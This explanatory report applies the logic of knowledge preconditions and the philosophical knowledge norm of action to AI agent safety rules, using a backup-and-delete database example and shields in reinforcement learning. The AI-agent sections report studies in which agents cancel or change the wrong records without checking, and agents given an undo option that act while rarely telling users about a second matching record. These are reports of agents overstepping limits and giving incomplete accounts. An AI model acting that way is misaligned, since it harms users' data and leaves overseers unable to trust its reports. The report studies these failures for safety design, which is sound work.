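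Anyone who can turn a dial is physically able to open a combination safe, but it would be misleading to tell someone who doesn't know the combination that they can open the safe by dialling it. Moore (1985), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, explains that such a person doesn't know which action to take. Similarly, a caller may know that phoning Smith means dialling Smith's number without knowing whether that number is 221-1111 or 221-1112.

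Knowing which action to take differs from knowing that a condition holds and from knowing how to reach a goal. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each want to open a safe without setting off an alarm. The safe opens silently only if the alarm is off, and it locks permanently after one wrong number. The alarm is in fact off.

- **Anna** can see that the alarm is off, so she knows that the condition holds. She doesn't know the combination and can't find it out.
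- **Ben** knows the combination, so he knows which action "dialling the combination" is. He can't check the alarm or switch it off.
- **Carla** doesn't know the combination or whether the alarm is off. But she knows that a button in the next room always leaves the alarm off, and that a note in the drawer gives the combination.

Only Carla knows how to open the safe silently. She can press the button, read the note and dial the number. By the time she dials, she will know everything that Anna and Ben know now.

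Anna does know that some number opens the safe. In every situation she can't rule out, there is such a number, but it isn't the same number in all of them. For Ben it is the same number in all of them. In symbols, with ∃c for "there is a number c such that", the difference lies in the order:

Anna: K_Anna ∃c (c opens the safe). Ben: ∃c K_Ben (c opens the safe).

Knowing how to reach a goal has the same structure as Ben's knowledge, with a plan in place of a number. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Distributed Knowing How*, describe it as having a plan that the agent knows it can carry out and that is certain to achieve the goal. Knowing only that some plan would work isn't enough.

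In one of their examples, a doctor knows that a patient has one disease but not whether the patient also has a second. The first disease can be cured in either case, but no single treatment works in both, so the doctor doesn't know how to cure it. A colleague knows that the patient has the second disease but isn't sure about the first. If the two pool their information, they know that the patient has both diseases and how to cure them with a combination of treatments.

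Some of the steps in Carla's plan serve only to gain knowledge. Moore's example of such a step is a test with litmus paper, which shows whether a solution is acid. Someone who walks into a room and sees red litmus paper on a table knows the paper's colour but nothing about the solution. To know that the solution is acid, they must also know that someone dipped the paper in it and that acid turns the paper red. Moore wanted a theory that derives the knowledge of acidity from these pieces of knowledge, instead of listing it as a result of the test.

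In *Knowledge Preconditions for Actions and Plans*, Morgenstern (1987) examined what agents need to know for more complex actions. Lochbaum restates her main observations in *The Use of Knowledge Preconditions in Language Processing*. An agent needs a recipe for any action that it can't perform at will, and it must be able to identify the objects involved. What counts as identifying an object depends on the purpose. A postal address is enough for sending a letter to John's house, but a visitor may need to know that the house is the only yellow one on the street.

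Lochbaum uses these requirements to explain why people ask questions while working together. An apprentice repairing an air compressor asks how to remove the flywheel because he lacks a recipe. Once he has one, he asks where the second screw is because he can't identify an object that the recipe mentions. Lochbaum requires only that the partners believe they have the right recipe and objects, since they may be mistaken. If they are, they can still try, but they won't succeed.

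### Why planners require known preconditions

Some planners, called epistemic planners, keep track of what the agent knows, as in Bacchus and Petrick's *Modeling an Agent's Incomplete Knowledge during Planning and Execution*. They often include an action in a plan only if the agent will know, when it acts, that the action's precondition holds. Otherwise the plan could fail in a situation that the agent can't rule out.

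Liu and Wang build this requirement into their definition of a strategy. A strategy gives the agent at most one action for each set of states that it can't tell apart, and that action must be possible in every state in the set. An agent that follows a strategy therefore always knows that its next action is possible. They don't derive the requirement from anything else, and a different definition could let agents attempt actions that may be impossible.

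The stipulation is still needed despite the basic theorem. Suppose a robot wants to leave through a door that may be locked. The door's being unlocked is a necessary condition for opening it, but the robot can try the door and open it without knowing that it is unlocked. Opening the door isn't a conscious action, because the robot's local state determines whether it pushes, not whether the door opens. Pushing is a conscious action, but the robot can push a locked door too, so the door's being unlocked isn't a necessary condition for pushing.

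Now suppose pushing a locked door sets off an alarm, and the designer forbids the robot ever to push one. Being unlocked is then a necessary condition for pushing the door, so by the theorem the robot must know the door is unlocked before it pushes.

Planners that require known preconditions in effect forbid the agent from ever choosing an action whose precondition is false. Since the agent's choice under a strategy depends only on its information, the theorem then implies that the agent must know the precondition. So the planner's requirement follows from the theorem once the designer excludes attempts that could fail from plans.

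The same decision determines whether an agent must know a safe's combination before dialling it. If the safe allows unlimited attempts, an agent that doesn't know the combination still knows how to open the safe, because it can try every number in turn. If the agent isn't allowed to dial a wrong number, the theorem implies that it must know that a number is correct before dialling it. Moore described this knowledge of which action to take.

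To follow the instruction "if P is true, do A, otherwise do B", an agent must know whether P is true. Moore had to stipulate this requirement in his earlier theory, but he later derived it by treating a plan as a description of a sequence of actions. Which actions the instruction describes depends on whether P is true, so an agent that doesn't know this doesn't know what to do.

The theorem leads to the same requirement without using descriptions. An agent that always follows the instruction correctly does A only when P is true and B only when P is false. If A and B are both conscious actions, then whenever the agent does A it knows that P is true, and whenever it does B it knows that P is false.

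### Should people act only on what they know?

Hawthorne and Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Action*, defend the knowledge norm of action, under which people should treat a proposition as a reason for acting only if they know it is true. They begin with the way people criticise one another. If Hannah leads Sarah down the wrong street on a hunch that a restaurant is there, Sarah can object that Hannah didn't know it was.

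Hawthorne and Stanley's lottery example shows that a belief that is very likely true may still be a bad reason for acting. You have a ticket in a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a prize of $5,000, and someone offers you one cent for it. You reason that the ticket will lose, so keeping it will bring you nothing, so you should take the cent. This reasoning is absurd, even though the ticket will almost certainly lose. Their explanation is that you don't know that it will lose.

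They also discuss conditional orders, which come closest to the situations that Moses's theorem covers. For example, a chef tells an assistant to take a cake out of the oven if it is done. An assistant who takes it out without knowing whether it is done has made a mistake, even if the cake turns out perfect.

Many philosophers would say these people need only a justified belief. Hawthorne and Stanley reply with the case of Mordechai, a soldier who goes missing in a war. His wife waits five years, reasonably concludes that he is dead, and remarries. When he returns, he can fairly complain that she remarried without knowing he had died.

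Hawthorne and Stanley also defend the converse claim that when the best choice depends on whether a proposition is true, anyone who knows the proposition may treat it as a reason. Critics have attacked both claims.

A driver at a fork in the road thinks the restaurant is probably on the left and has no way to check. Turning left is sensible, even though the driver doesn't know the restaurant is there. Hawthorne and Stanley agree, but say the driver's reason should be something known, such as that the restaurant is more likely to be on the left, or that three out of five people said it was. One difficulty remains, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, because people can act sensibly on a degree of confidence without knowing exactly what that degree is.

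Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, describes a woman who checks a railway website and leaves work at noon to catch the 12.20 train. A hacker has replaced the timetable with last season's, which also lists a 12.20 train. Her belief is true and justified, but most philosophers would deny that it is knowledge, because she is right by luck. It still seems appropriate for her to rely on it.

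Hawthorne and Stanley would say that she breaks the norm but has a good excuse. Brown finds this unconvincing and gives a case in which ignorance is no excuse for failing to act. Her partner comes home without potatoes after reading a shopping list that included them. The list was a fake the children had made for fun, but the family really had run out of potatoes. He can't defend himself by saying he had only a justified true belief that they needed potatoes. He should have relied on that belief and bought some.

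In *On Treating Something as a Reason for Action* (2009), Littlejohn reported that many epistemologists wanted to replace the knowledge norm with one based on justification. Littlejohn argued in *Must we act only on what we know?* (2009) that people may treat something as a reason without knowing it.

In Brown's best-known case, a surgeon examines a patient in the morning and decides to remove the diseased left kidney. That afternoon, with the patient under anaesthetic, she stops to read the notes. A puzzled student asks whether she knows which kidney it is. A nurse replies that of course the surgeon knows, but that she shouldn't operate without checking, because removing the wrong kidney would be terrible. If the nurse is right, knowing something isn't always enough to justify acting on it.

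Extreme bets raise the same problem. Liz knows that she was born in England, but she would be foolish to accept a bet that pays £1 if she was and costs her her home if she wasn't. Hawthorne and Stanley offer several replies to such cases, and Brown answers each of them:

- High stakes may destroy knowledge, so that Liz no longer knows where she was born once she is offered the bet. But Liz should also refuse to risk £3 for a tiny fraction of a penny, and there the stakes are low. Brown adds that the reply is circular if the norm is meant to help prove that knowledge depends on the stakes.
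- Liz may know where she was born without knowing that she knows it, which would make our judgements about the bet unclear. Brown objects that this kind of ignorance arises in borderline cases of knowledge, and Liz's birthplace isn't one.
- Accepting the bet may be right but reveal a dangerous habit of trusting one's own beliefs too much. Brown replies that if Liz could easily be wrong in similar cases, she doesn't really know. If she would be wrong only very rarely, the habit may not be a fault.

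Brown concludes that the standard varies with the situation and may be lower than knowledge, equal to it or higher. *Knowledge and Practical Reason* adds that asking what seems "appropriate" does not easily settle the question, because the word can apply to the person, their character, their beliefs, their reasoning or the resulting action.

The objections to the norm's first claim seem stronger than the replies. Calling the traveller's conduct excusable preserves the norm, but it doesn't explain why the partner was wrong not to act on a belief that fell short of knowledge.

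### Comparing the norm with the theorem

The theorem's first premise, which the norm lacks, is that a condition is true in every possible run whenever the agent acts. An owner can sell a lottery ticket whether or not it will lose, so the theorem doesn't imply that the seller must know that it will lose. Hawthorne and Stanley instead criticise the seller for basing the sale on a proposition that the seller didn't know.

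The theorem's other premise is that the agent's local state determines whether it acts. The theorem applies however the agent reaches its decision, even if it doesn't reason at all. The norm, by contrast, is about reasoning. In another of Hawthorne and Stanley's examples, a doctor performs a risky but worthwhile operation. If the doctor decides to operate because the patient "will not die", the reason is unacceptable even though the decision is right.

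The norm and the theorem also differ in that a person can violate the norm, perhaps with an excuse, but no agent can violate the theorem. Suppose the chef's assistant guesses that the cake is done, takes it out, and happens to be right. The assistant has still violated the norm. The theorem implies that, if the decision depends only on the assistant's local state, there is another possible run in which the assistant takes out an unfinished cake.

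"Know" also has different meanings in the two claims. In everyday speech, the surgeon knows which kidney is diseased because she remembers the morning's examination. In the technical sense, she doesn't know it if the system includes a run in which she has the same memories but is mistaken. A hospital that wants to rule out every such mistake must therefore make her check the notes, and even that isn't enough if the notes can contain the same mistake.

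Technical knowledge can also be easier to have than ordinary knowledge because it requires neither belief nor justification, as Moses's light switch example shows. An agent that knows something in the technical sense also knows that it knows it, by positive introspection, so Hawthorne and Stanley's suggestion that Liz might know without knowing that she knows cannot apply to technical knowledge.

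Deriving a norm from the theorem would require adding that people should act only in ways that can never turn out badly. Few people would accept this because, as Brown points out, it is often rational to cross a road that looks clear, although people who do so are occasionally wrong. Even with this addition, the norm would demand knowledge in the technical sense, which is not what Hawthorne and Stanley mean by "knowledge".

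Counterexamples to the norm don't count against the theorem either. The woman who relies on the hacked timetable acts reasonably, but her way of deciding when to leave doesn't guarantee that there is a train. If she had relied on a different old timetable, she could have left at noon for a train that no longer ran.

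## What a safety condition requires an AI agent to know

Many safety rules for AI agents have the form "perform this action only if this condition holds". The basic theorem applies to an agent that never breaks such a rule and whose local state determines whether it acts. Whenever such an agent performs the action, it knows that the condition holds.

Suppose a company uses a software agent to free storage space. The agent may delete a database only if a usable backup exists, meaning one from which an engineer could restore all the data. The example's situations, figures and conclusions are this report's own application of the theorem, except for findings credited to a named study.

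### When the agent may delete the database

The agent's local state includes its instructions, the user's request, the rest of its context and the results from its tools. The agent has two tools. One looks up the database in a catalogue of backups, and the other runs a restore test, which loads a backup on a spare server and checks that the data are undamaged.

Assume for now that the agent follows a fixed rule, that nothing changes while it works, and that the restore test never errs. The designer considers four situations possible:

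| Situation | Usable backup? | Catalogue | Restore test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact: last night's backup worked | Yes | Lists a backup | Passes |
| Corrupted: the backup job wrote a damaged file | No | Lists a backup | Fails |
| Missing: no backup job ran | No | Lists nothing | Can't run |
| Unlisted: an engineer made a good copy by hand | Yes | Lists nothing | Can't run |

The agent may delete the database only if a usable backup exists in every situation that fits its local state:

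| What the agent has in its local state | Situations that fit | May it delete? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the request | All four | No |
| A catalogue entry | Intact, corrupted | No |
| An empty catalogue result | Missing, unlisted | No |
| A catalogue entry and a failed restore test | Corrupted | No |
| A catalogue entry and a passed restore test | Intact | Yes |

Without the restore test, an agent that always obeyed the rule could never delete anything. A program that deletes whenever the catalogue lists a backup may work for years, but it will destroy the only good copy the first time a backup is corrupted.

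The user might add, "There's a backup, so go ahead." This statement rules out a situation only if no user would ever make it in that situation. A user who has read the same catalogue could make it when the backup is corrupted, so it doesn't rule out a corrupted backup.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) applies the same idea to agents built on language models. It defines an agent's evidence as the set of states that could have produced what the agent has observed. A claim is settled if it is true in all of those states, which is the theorem's definition of knowledge.

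### When a tool result fits more than one situation

Zhao and colleagues gave 36 agents requests such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, when two reservations matched the name. The agents should have asked which one the user meant. What they did depended on the search tool:

- When the search listed both reservations, the agents cancelled one without asking in 20% of runs.
- When it showed one reservation and a count of two, they did so in 54% of runs.
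- When it showed only the first match and gave no sign of another, they did so in 79% of runs, almost the same as the 80% when only one reservation existed.

Agents that saw the count of matching reservations had the information they needed but often failed to use it. Three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, always looked up the second reservation when they saw the count, and then never cancelled either one. But when the search showed only the first match, they cancelled a reservation in at least 93% of runs. Better reasoning helped them use evidence of a second reservation, but could not make up for missing evidence.

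What the user said also affected whether agents acted. When users said that there was only one reservation, and the count showed two, agents that normally acted reliably went ahead with the cancellation in 78% of runs instead of 65%. In another task, users asked agents to delete or deactivate a record and said that nothing belonged to it, while the tool counted one item. This statement reduced the share of runs in which agents acted from 67% to 28%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents check claims about the record they are about to change, but accept claims about other records without checking.

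A similar search tool would change the backup example. Suppose the company has two databases called "orders", one for real sales and one for testing, and the catalogue shows only the first match. The agent could run a successful restore test on the testing database's backup while the sales database has no backup, so passing the test would no longer show that the agent may delete the sales database.

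Such tools are common. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 418 lookup tools. Of those that agents use outside benchmarks and that limit the number of results, about two in five did not indicate when more records existed.

### A check can go out of date

So far we have assumed that nothing changes while the agent works. Without that assumption, the restore test could pass at 2.00, an automatic clean-up job could remove old backups at 2.05, and the agent could delete the database at 2.06.

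At 2.06 the agent still has the passed test in its local state, but that state is the same whether or not the clean-up job has run. So the agent doesn't know that a usable backup exists now, although it still knows that one existed at 2.00, because that fact is stable.

Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) defines it for agents built on language models as a case where an agent reads the state of something in one step and relies on it in a later step, but the state changes in between. The study tested a combination of rewriting prompts, monitoring for changes and merging tool calls. According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), this reduced the rate of such flaws in the agents' runs from 12% to 8%.

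*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines agents that use a web browser. A page can change while the model is working out its next action, and browsers offer no single step that both checks the page and acts on it. Checking the page again just before acting reduces the danger, but leaves a short gap in which the page can still change.

To satisfy the rule in every run, the designer needs a guarantee that the backup will last from the restore test until the deletion. For example, the backup system could keep every backup for at least an hour after a restore test. An agent with a clock would then know that the backup still exists if the deletion takes effect less than an hour after the test. Alternatively, the agent could lock the backup before testing it and unlock it only after the deletion.

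The gap can be much longer for agents that keep memories between sessions. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) describes an agent that remembers a folder as holding only temporary files. If the folder has since come to hold shared results, access controls would still let the agent delete them, and its outdated memory would support doing so. Asking the user "are you sure?" may not settle whether deletion is safe, but checking who owns the folder and where its path leads can.

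### Conditions about the future

The company wants to be able to restore the data later, so having a backup at the moment of deletion is not enough. Suppose the rule is therefore "delete the database only if it will be possible to restore the data for the next 90 days".

The theorem applies to this condition too, so the agent must know that the backup will survive. If the system includes a run in which a fire destroys the backup next week, and the agent's local state today is the same in that run, the agent can't delete the database. If such a fire is always possible, the agent can never delete it.

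A designer can replace the condition with one about the present, such as "two tested copies exist at different sites, and both are locked for 90 days". The agent can know this, but the rule now guarantees less than the company wanted, because two fires could still destroy both copies.

An agent can also know something about the future because of restrictions on what other agents do. *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Intersection Protocols* (Alpturer, Halpern and van der Meyden, 2024) mentions an example by Bonollo and colleagues in which programs must take turns using a shared resource. A program may start when it knows that no other program will start before it has finished. It can know this in advance if all the others follow a protocol that makes them wait.

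In the backup example, the designer must also consider what the deleting agent might do later. It might delete the backup next week to free more space. If the agent chooses actions at random, even a tiny chance that it will delete the backup means it can't know today that the backup will survive. The designer could rule this out by denying the agent permission to delete backups.

### Agents that sample their actions

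If a language model samples the agent's actions, deletion may not be a conscious action. But the model's choice doesn't affect whether a usable backup exists now, so an agent that never breaks the rule must still know that one exists when it deletes.

Zhao and colleagues prove a related result about how often an agent acts. Suppose that for every lookup available to the agent, each possible result is as likely in one situation as in another. Then the agent is equally likely in both situations to act before asking the user a question. This is because it starts with the same information in both, so it chooses its first lookup with the same probabilities. The results of that lookup also have the same probabilities, and the same reasoning applies to each later step.

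If the agent can use only the catalogue, it can't tell an intact backup from a corrupted one. If it deletes the database in 80% of runs with an intact backup, it will also delete it in 80% of runs with a corrupted one. To never delete the database when the backup is corrupted, it must also never delete it when the backup is intact.

Weak evidence helps only a little. Suppose a warning appears in the catalogue for 5% of corrupted backups and never for intact ones. Zhao and colleagues' bound then limits the difference between the deletion rates for corrupted and intact backups to five percentage points, so the agent would still delete the database in at least 75% of the corrupted cases.

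Telling the agent to be careful has the same limitation. If the agent can't tell two situations apart, an extra instruction changes its behaviour equally in both. Zhao and colleagues tested an instruction to act only within what the user's words authorised. When only one record existed, the instruction reduced the rate of action by more than 20 percentage points for most agents. When a second record existed but the search didn't return it, each agent's rate stayed within nine points of its rate with one record. The instruction made agents act less often, but hardly helped them avoid the cases where acting was wrong.

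### When "known" means "assumed"

In the original example, the agent is allowed to delete the database once a restore test has passed. If the designer has overlooked that deleting a database on this storage system also deletes its backups, the data will be lost even though the agent passes every check and the proof that it follows the rule is valid for the designer's model.

If the designer adds these runs to the system, the agent no longer knows that a usable backup will exist once the deletion takes effect, just as the light switch doesn't know that the lamp is shining if bulbs can burn out. The claim "the agent deletes only when it knows that a backup exists" is therefore incomplete. Adding "provided that restore tests never err, nobody removes the backup, and deleting the database leaves its backups alone" would let engineers check each assumption.

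Akewar and Ranjan's SafeCommit system lists situations that might be the actual one, discards the least plausible, and lets an agent act only if the action is safe in all the rest. If the original list is complete, the actual situation remains after the discards with probability at least 1 − α, so the chance of an unsafe action is at most α. If the original list has probability β of omitting the actual situation, the limit rises to α + β. This guarantee is weaker than knowledge whenever α or β is above zero.

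In a simulation with α set to 5%, the agent acted unsafely in 2.6% of cases when the list always included the actual situation. The rate rose to 10.1% when the list omitted the actual situation about 10% of the time. Better calibration can't solve this problem, because it affects only situations already on the list.

Including every conceivable failure doesn't work either. If the system contains a run in which the restore test reports success on a corrupted backup, the agent can't know from a passed test that the backup is good, so it can never delete anything. The designer has to decide which failures to rule out by assumption, and this decision affects safety as much as the agent's program does.

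### The cost of refusing

The rule also stops the agent from taking some actions that would be safe. If an engineer has made a good copy of the database that isn't in the catalogue, the agent must refuse to delete the original, just as a disconnected cash machine must refuse a customer with plenty of money.

Moses gives the example of a self-driving car that may enter an intersection only if there is no cross-traffic. By the theorem, the car must know that there is none when it enters. Alpturer and colleagues studied intersections where cars decide among themselves who goes first. In their basic design, a car goes if it knows that it is at the front of its lane and that the rules permit its move, and otherwise it waits.

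If cars can't communicate and have no sensors that detect other cars, a car can't tell an empty side road from a busy one, so it has to wait its turn even when no other car is there and it could go safely. Alpturer and colleagues prove that in this case a protocol that works much like a traffic light is optimal in one precise sense.

If the cars at the front of each lane broadcast where they are and where they want to go, many more cars can cross at once when the intersection is busy. If broadcasts can fail, a car that receives nothing from a lane must allow for the possibility that a car is there. The same is true if some older cars have no radio.

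In Akewar and Ranjan's simulation, an agent that always acted on the most plausible interpretation of its information completed 58.8% of its tasks and acted unsafely in the other 41.2%. When SafeCommit had no way to gather more information, it acted unsafely in only 2.5% of cases, but it refused to act in more than half and completed only 44.7% of tasks. When it could make up to two checks, it completed 97.4% of tasks and acted unsafely in 2.6%. The simulation used simple cases with three to six possible situations and checks that always gave correct answers.

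Checking everything can also keep an agent from completing tasks. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. An agent that never checked its memories before acting completed 35.5% of its tasks, while one that ran every available check completed 11%. The checks reduced harmful actions from 19% to 6% of cases.

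### Four ways to let the agent act

A designer can give the agent more information. *Before Agents Decide* (2026) argues that agents should take actions specifically to improve their evidence, much as someone solving a Rubik's Cube turns it to see the other faces. The restore test is one such action. A useful check must give different results in the situations the agent needs to tell apart. Rereading the catalogue would not help, because its entry is the same whether the backup is intact or corrupted.

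Asking the user helps only if the agent can tell from the answer which situation it is in. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code to a simulated shop. In 14 cases, two of the newest models said they might have mixed up the customers but still changed an account. In ten of these, the user had given an answer that couldn't distinguish the two customers.

An interlock can remove the bad runs. The company could replace the delete command with one that makes a new copy, tests it, and deletes the database only if the test passes. If the copying and testing are reliable, there is no run in which this command deletes a database that has no usable backup. The agent can then use the command without checking anything first.

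An agent can also learn from an interlock that a condition holds. In an example from *I Would If I Could* (2026), a robot doesn't know which room it is in. It learns that it has permission to perform a certain action only outside Bob's room, and works out from this where it is. Similarly, if the system offers the delete command only while a tested backup exists, the agent knows that one exists whenever the command is available.

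Zhao and colleagues tested an interlock in the simulated shop. With the original lookup tool, when two customers shared a name and the wrong one came first in the records, agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. The interlock made the tool ask for a street address and withhold the account until the address matched. Agents then could not change the wrong account, provided that users knew their address and gave it truthfully. They completed 66.5% of tasks, about the same as the 66% they completed when only one customer had the name. Showing agents both customers with partly hidden addresses worked less well, because the agents revealed the other customer's street in nearly two thirds of the relevant conversations.

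The designer can also give the decision to a better-informed component. For example, the company's backup service runs the restore tests and controls the clean-up job, so it can make sure that a backup survives until the deletion is complete. The agent would then only send a request, and the theorem would apply to the backup service instead. A human administrator could also make the decision, but would know no more than the agent if they saw only the catalogue.

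Finally, the company can weaken the rule. Zhao and colleagues would let an agent act without settling a claim if the user has resolved the doubt or authorised the action anyway. They would also let it act if it reports the doubt while the user can still undo the action. For instance, the agent could move the database to a recycle bin for 30 days and tell its owner that it found no tested backup.

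The warning is essential to this remedy. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 agents a way to undo their actions, agents that had previously held back acted more often. Twelve of the 13 acted when the search counted a second matching record, but 11 of those 12 mentioned the second record to the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

### Should an agent ever act without knowing?

Wang and colleagues argue that how much an agent should check depends on what it is about to do. An agent that remembers a customer's address from sixty days ago can reasonably use it to send routine documents, but should confirm it before sending something valuable.

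The same reasoning applies to the database. Suppose the catalogue lists a backup, and there is a 2% chance that it is unusable. Refusing to delete the database costs $100 in storage and staff time. A restore test costs $10 and now gives the wrong result 5% of the time, whether or not the backup is usable. Let L be the cost of losing the data. The agent has three main options:

- If it deletes the database at once, the expected cost is 0.02 × L.
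- If it refuses, the cost is $100.
- If it runs the test and deletes only after a pass, the expected cost is $16.80 + 0.001 × L. The test costs $10. It fails with probability 0.068, which adds $6.80 for refusing. With probability 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, the backup is unusable but passes.

Deleting at once is cheapest if L is below about $884. From there up to $83,200, the agent should run the test. Above $83,200, it should refuse without testing, because even a passed test would leave too much risk to justify the cost of running it. Wang and colleagues prove that an imperfect check generally leads to these three ranges, although the middle one disappears if the check is too expensive. If the test never erred, its expected cost would be $12 regardless of the data's value, so refusing outright would never be better than testing.

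A strict rule is the extreme case of this calculation. If the remaining probability of disaster is p, acting is better than refusing only when p × L is less than the loss from refusing. As L grows, the largest acceptable p shrinks towards zero. If L is greater than any finite loss from refusing, p must be exactly zero, which in Zamir and Moses's model means that the agent must know that the condition holds.

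When the possible loss is small, a strict rule can be wasteful. If the data are worth $500, deleting the database at once has an expected cost of $10, while refusing costs $100. Wang and colleagues also point out that a system that refuses too often harms users with legitimate requests. And since a strict rule depends on assumptions about which runs are possible, in practice some risk remains outside the model, where nobody has estimated it.

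But the calculation can favor the wrong action if its estimates are wrong. Suppose the data are worth $50,000. With a 2% chance that the backup is unusable, testing the backup and deleting the data only if it passes has an expected cost of about $67, which is less than the cost of refusing. If the chance is actually 20%, the expected cost is $533, more than five times the cost of refusing.

Wang and colleagues' results show how hard such estimates can be. Their system lets an agent act only if the expected loss and the probability of serious harm are both below fixed limits. The full system approved no harmful actions in the simulated environment for which they developed it. When they moved its central decision method to AppWorld and recalibrated it there, harmful actions occurred in 7.9% of cases. The measures of harm in both environments left out damage to reputation and delayed harm.

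Many agents can also make the same mistake at once. If a fault in the backup software makes restore tests pass when they should fail, every agent that relies on the software may delete data on the same day. A calculation that treats each deletion as a separate small risk would not account for this.

The case for a strict rule is therefore strongest when the harm would be large and permanent and a reliable check is easy. It is weaker when people can undo mistakes or when refusing to act is also dangerous. Suppose a hospital's computers will stop working unless the agent frees some storage space within minutes. Deleting a database is the only way to do this, and the agent can't tell in time whether the backup is intact or corrupted. No program can satisfy both a requirement to free the space in every such emergency and a requirement never to delete a database without a usable backup. The designer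 has to provide another option, such as spare storage, or decide in advance which requirement takes priority.

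## Testing whether the condition is known before an AI agent acts

A rule such as "delete the database only if a usable backup exists" requires an agent to rule out every situation in which the backup is missing or damaged. In a small environment, a program can check before each action that the action is safe in every situation that fits the available information. Researchers call such a program a shield. They developed shields for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, and will sooner or later try something dangerous.

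### How a shield keeps track of what is possible

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) combines shields with modern learning algorithms in environments that the agent can only partly observe. The shield requires a model that lists the environment's states, the moves between states that each action can cause, and the observations that each state can produce, but the model doesn't have to include probabilities for any of these.

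The shield maintains a set B of states that the environment could be in now:

1. At the start, B contains every possible starting state that fits the first observation.
2. Before each step, the shield allows an action only if it is safe from every state in B.
3. The agent takes one of the allowed actions, a, and receives an observation, z.
4. The shield works out which states the action could have led to from any state in B. It keeps those that can produce z, and they become the new B. It then returns to step 2.

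In symbols, the new set is

B' = {s' : P(s' | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and O(z | s') > 0},

where P(s' | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s', and O(z | s') is the probability of observing z in s'.

"Safe" here covers later steps as well as the next one. Suppose a one-way door leads into a corridor with a trap at one end and the exit at the other, and the robot can't tell which end is which. Each direction in the corridor is safe in only one of the two possible cases, so the shield has to stop the robot from going through the door.

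This procedure applies the knowledge test to the shield's model. Let R be all the runs that the model allows, and let the shield's local state be its full record of actions and observations. At the start, B contains exactly the states that fit this record, and each update keeps a state exactly when some run with the same record could have reached it. B therefore always contains the states at all the points that the shield can't distinguish from the actual one. If an action is safe from every state in B, the shield knows that the action is safe.

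The knowledge of preconditions principle implies that this test is no stricter than necessary. This holds even for a learning agent that picks actions at random, because the current state determines whether an action is safe. A shield that allows every action that passes the test therefore blocks only actions that would break the rule in some run of the model.

### A robot on nine cells

Suppose a robot moves one cell at a time on this grid, and stays where it is if it runs into a wall:

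| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | | | Exit |
| **2** | | | |
| **1** | Possible start | Possible start | Trap |

The robot can see only whether it is in the trap, at the exit or in an ordinary cell. It starts in a1 but can't tell whether it is there or in b1, so B = {a1, b1}. Moving right from a1 would take it safely to b1, but the same move from b1 would take it into the trap, so the shield blocks the move.

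If the robot goes left, it runs into the wall and stays in a1. If it had started in b1, it would have moved to a1. So B = {a1}, and the shield allows the robot to go right. The robot now knows where it is without having seen anything new, because going left led to the same cell from both possible starts.

Going up twice instead gives B = {a3, b3}. The robot can then safely go right, which takes it to b3 or the exit. It sees an ordinary cell, which rules out the exit, so B = {b3}. One more step to the right takes it to the exit.

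### What shields achieve

Carr and colleagues tested agents in six simulated environments, including mazes with hidden traps and a chase with a faster robot. Agents trained with a standard algorithm broke the safety requirement in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes without a shield, and in none with one.

When the researchers suddenly switched the shield off after 1,000 episodes, agents averaged 1,867 violations during training. Phasing it out reduced the average to 27. The agents had mostly learned to choose actions the shield allowed, but without the shield they could still choose others.

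Carr and colleagues also gave some agents the set B without a shield to enforce the test. These agents had all the information they needed to recognise unsafe actions but still took some. Like the program that never checks the clock in the maximum task, they had the knowledge but no reliable test for it.

A shield doesn't make an agent look for missing information either. In the chase, the agent could scan the whole grid instead of moving, and a scan can rule out some possible states. An agent that picked randomly among the actions the shield allowed reached the goal in only 8% of episodes, compared with about 1% without a shield.

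### Large environments and unreliable cameras

The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of states, and even the nine-cell grid has 511 non-empty sets. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) therefore divides an environment into overlapping parts and computes a smaller shield for each. An agent may take an action only if all the shields allow it. On a 20-by-20 grid of obstacles, computing a single shield exceeded the time limit, but computing the smaller ones took about 27 minutes.

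Unreliable observations cause a different problem. Suppose an aircraft steers along a taxiway using a camera and a neural network that sometimes misjudges the aircraft's position. If almost any position could produce almost any reading, the set B stays so large that every action is unsafe from some state in it. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) found that the set-based shield blocked almost every run of such a task from the first step.

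One test replaces knowledge with a weaker requirement, that an action must be safe with at least some chosen probability. Because the camera's error rates can only be estimated, the test uses a range for each and requires the action to reach the chosen probability under every combination of rates in those ranges.

In one example, the shield's degree of belief that the system is in state 1 starts between 40% and 60%. After an observation that favours state 1, it is between about 54% and 87%. With a threshold of 50%, the shield allows an action that is safe only in state 1, but with a threshold of 60% it blocks the action.

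Scarbro and Mangal compared this with a shield that uses a single estimate of each error rate. At the settings with the fewest failures for each shield, the results were:

| Shield | Taxiing: failed | Taxiing: stuck | Obstacle grid: failed | Obstacle grid: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single estimate | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
| Range of error rates | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses another method, in which the camera software reports a set of likely positions instead of one. In a separate taxiing comparison, the method's most cautious setting failed in 12.5% of runs but got stuck in 85.5%, meaning that the shield blocked every action.

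With a probability threshold, the safety guarantee also weakens with every step. If each action is safe with probability at least 0.95, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is 0.95^20, or about 36%. In the tests, the aircraft did better than this guarantee. If an agent instead knows that each action is safe, it stays safe however many steps it takes.

### When the shield's model is wrong

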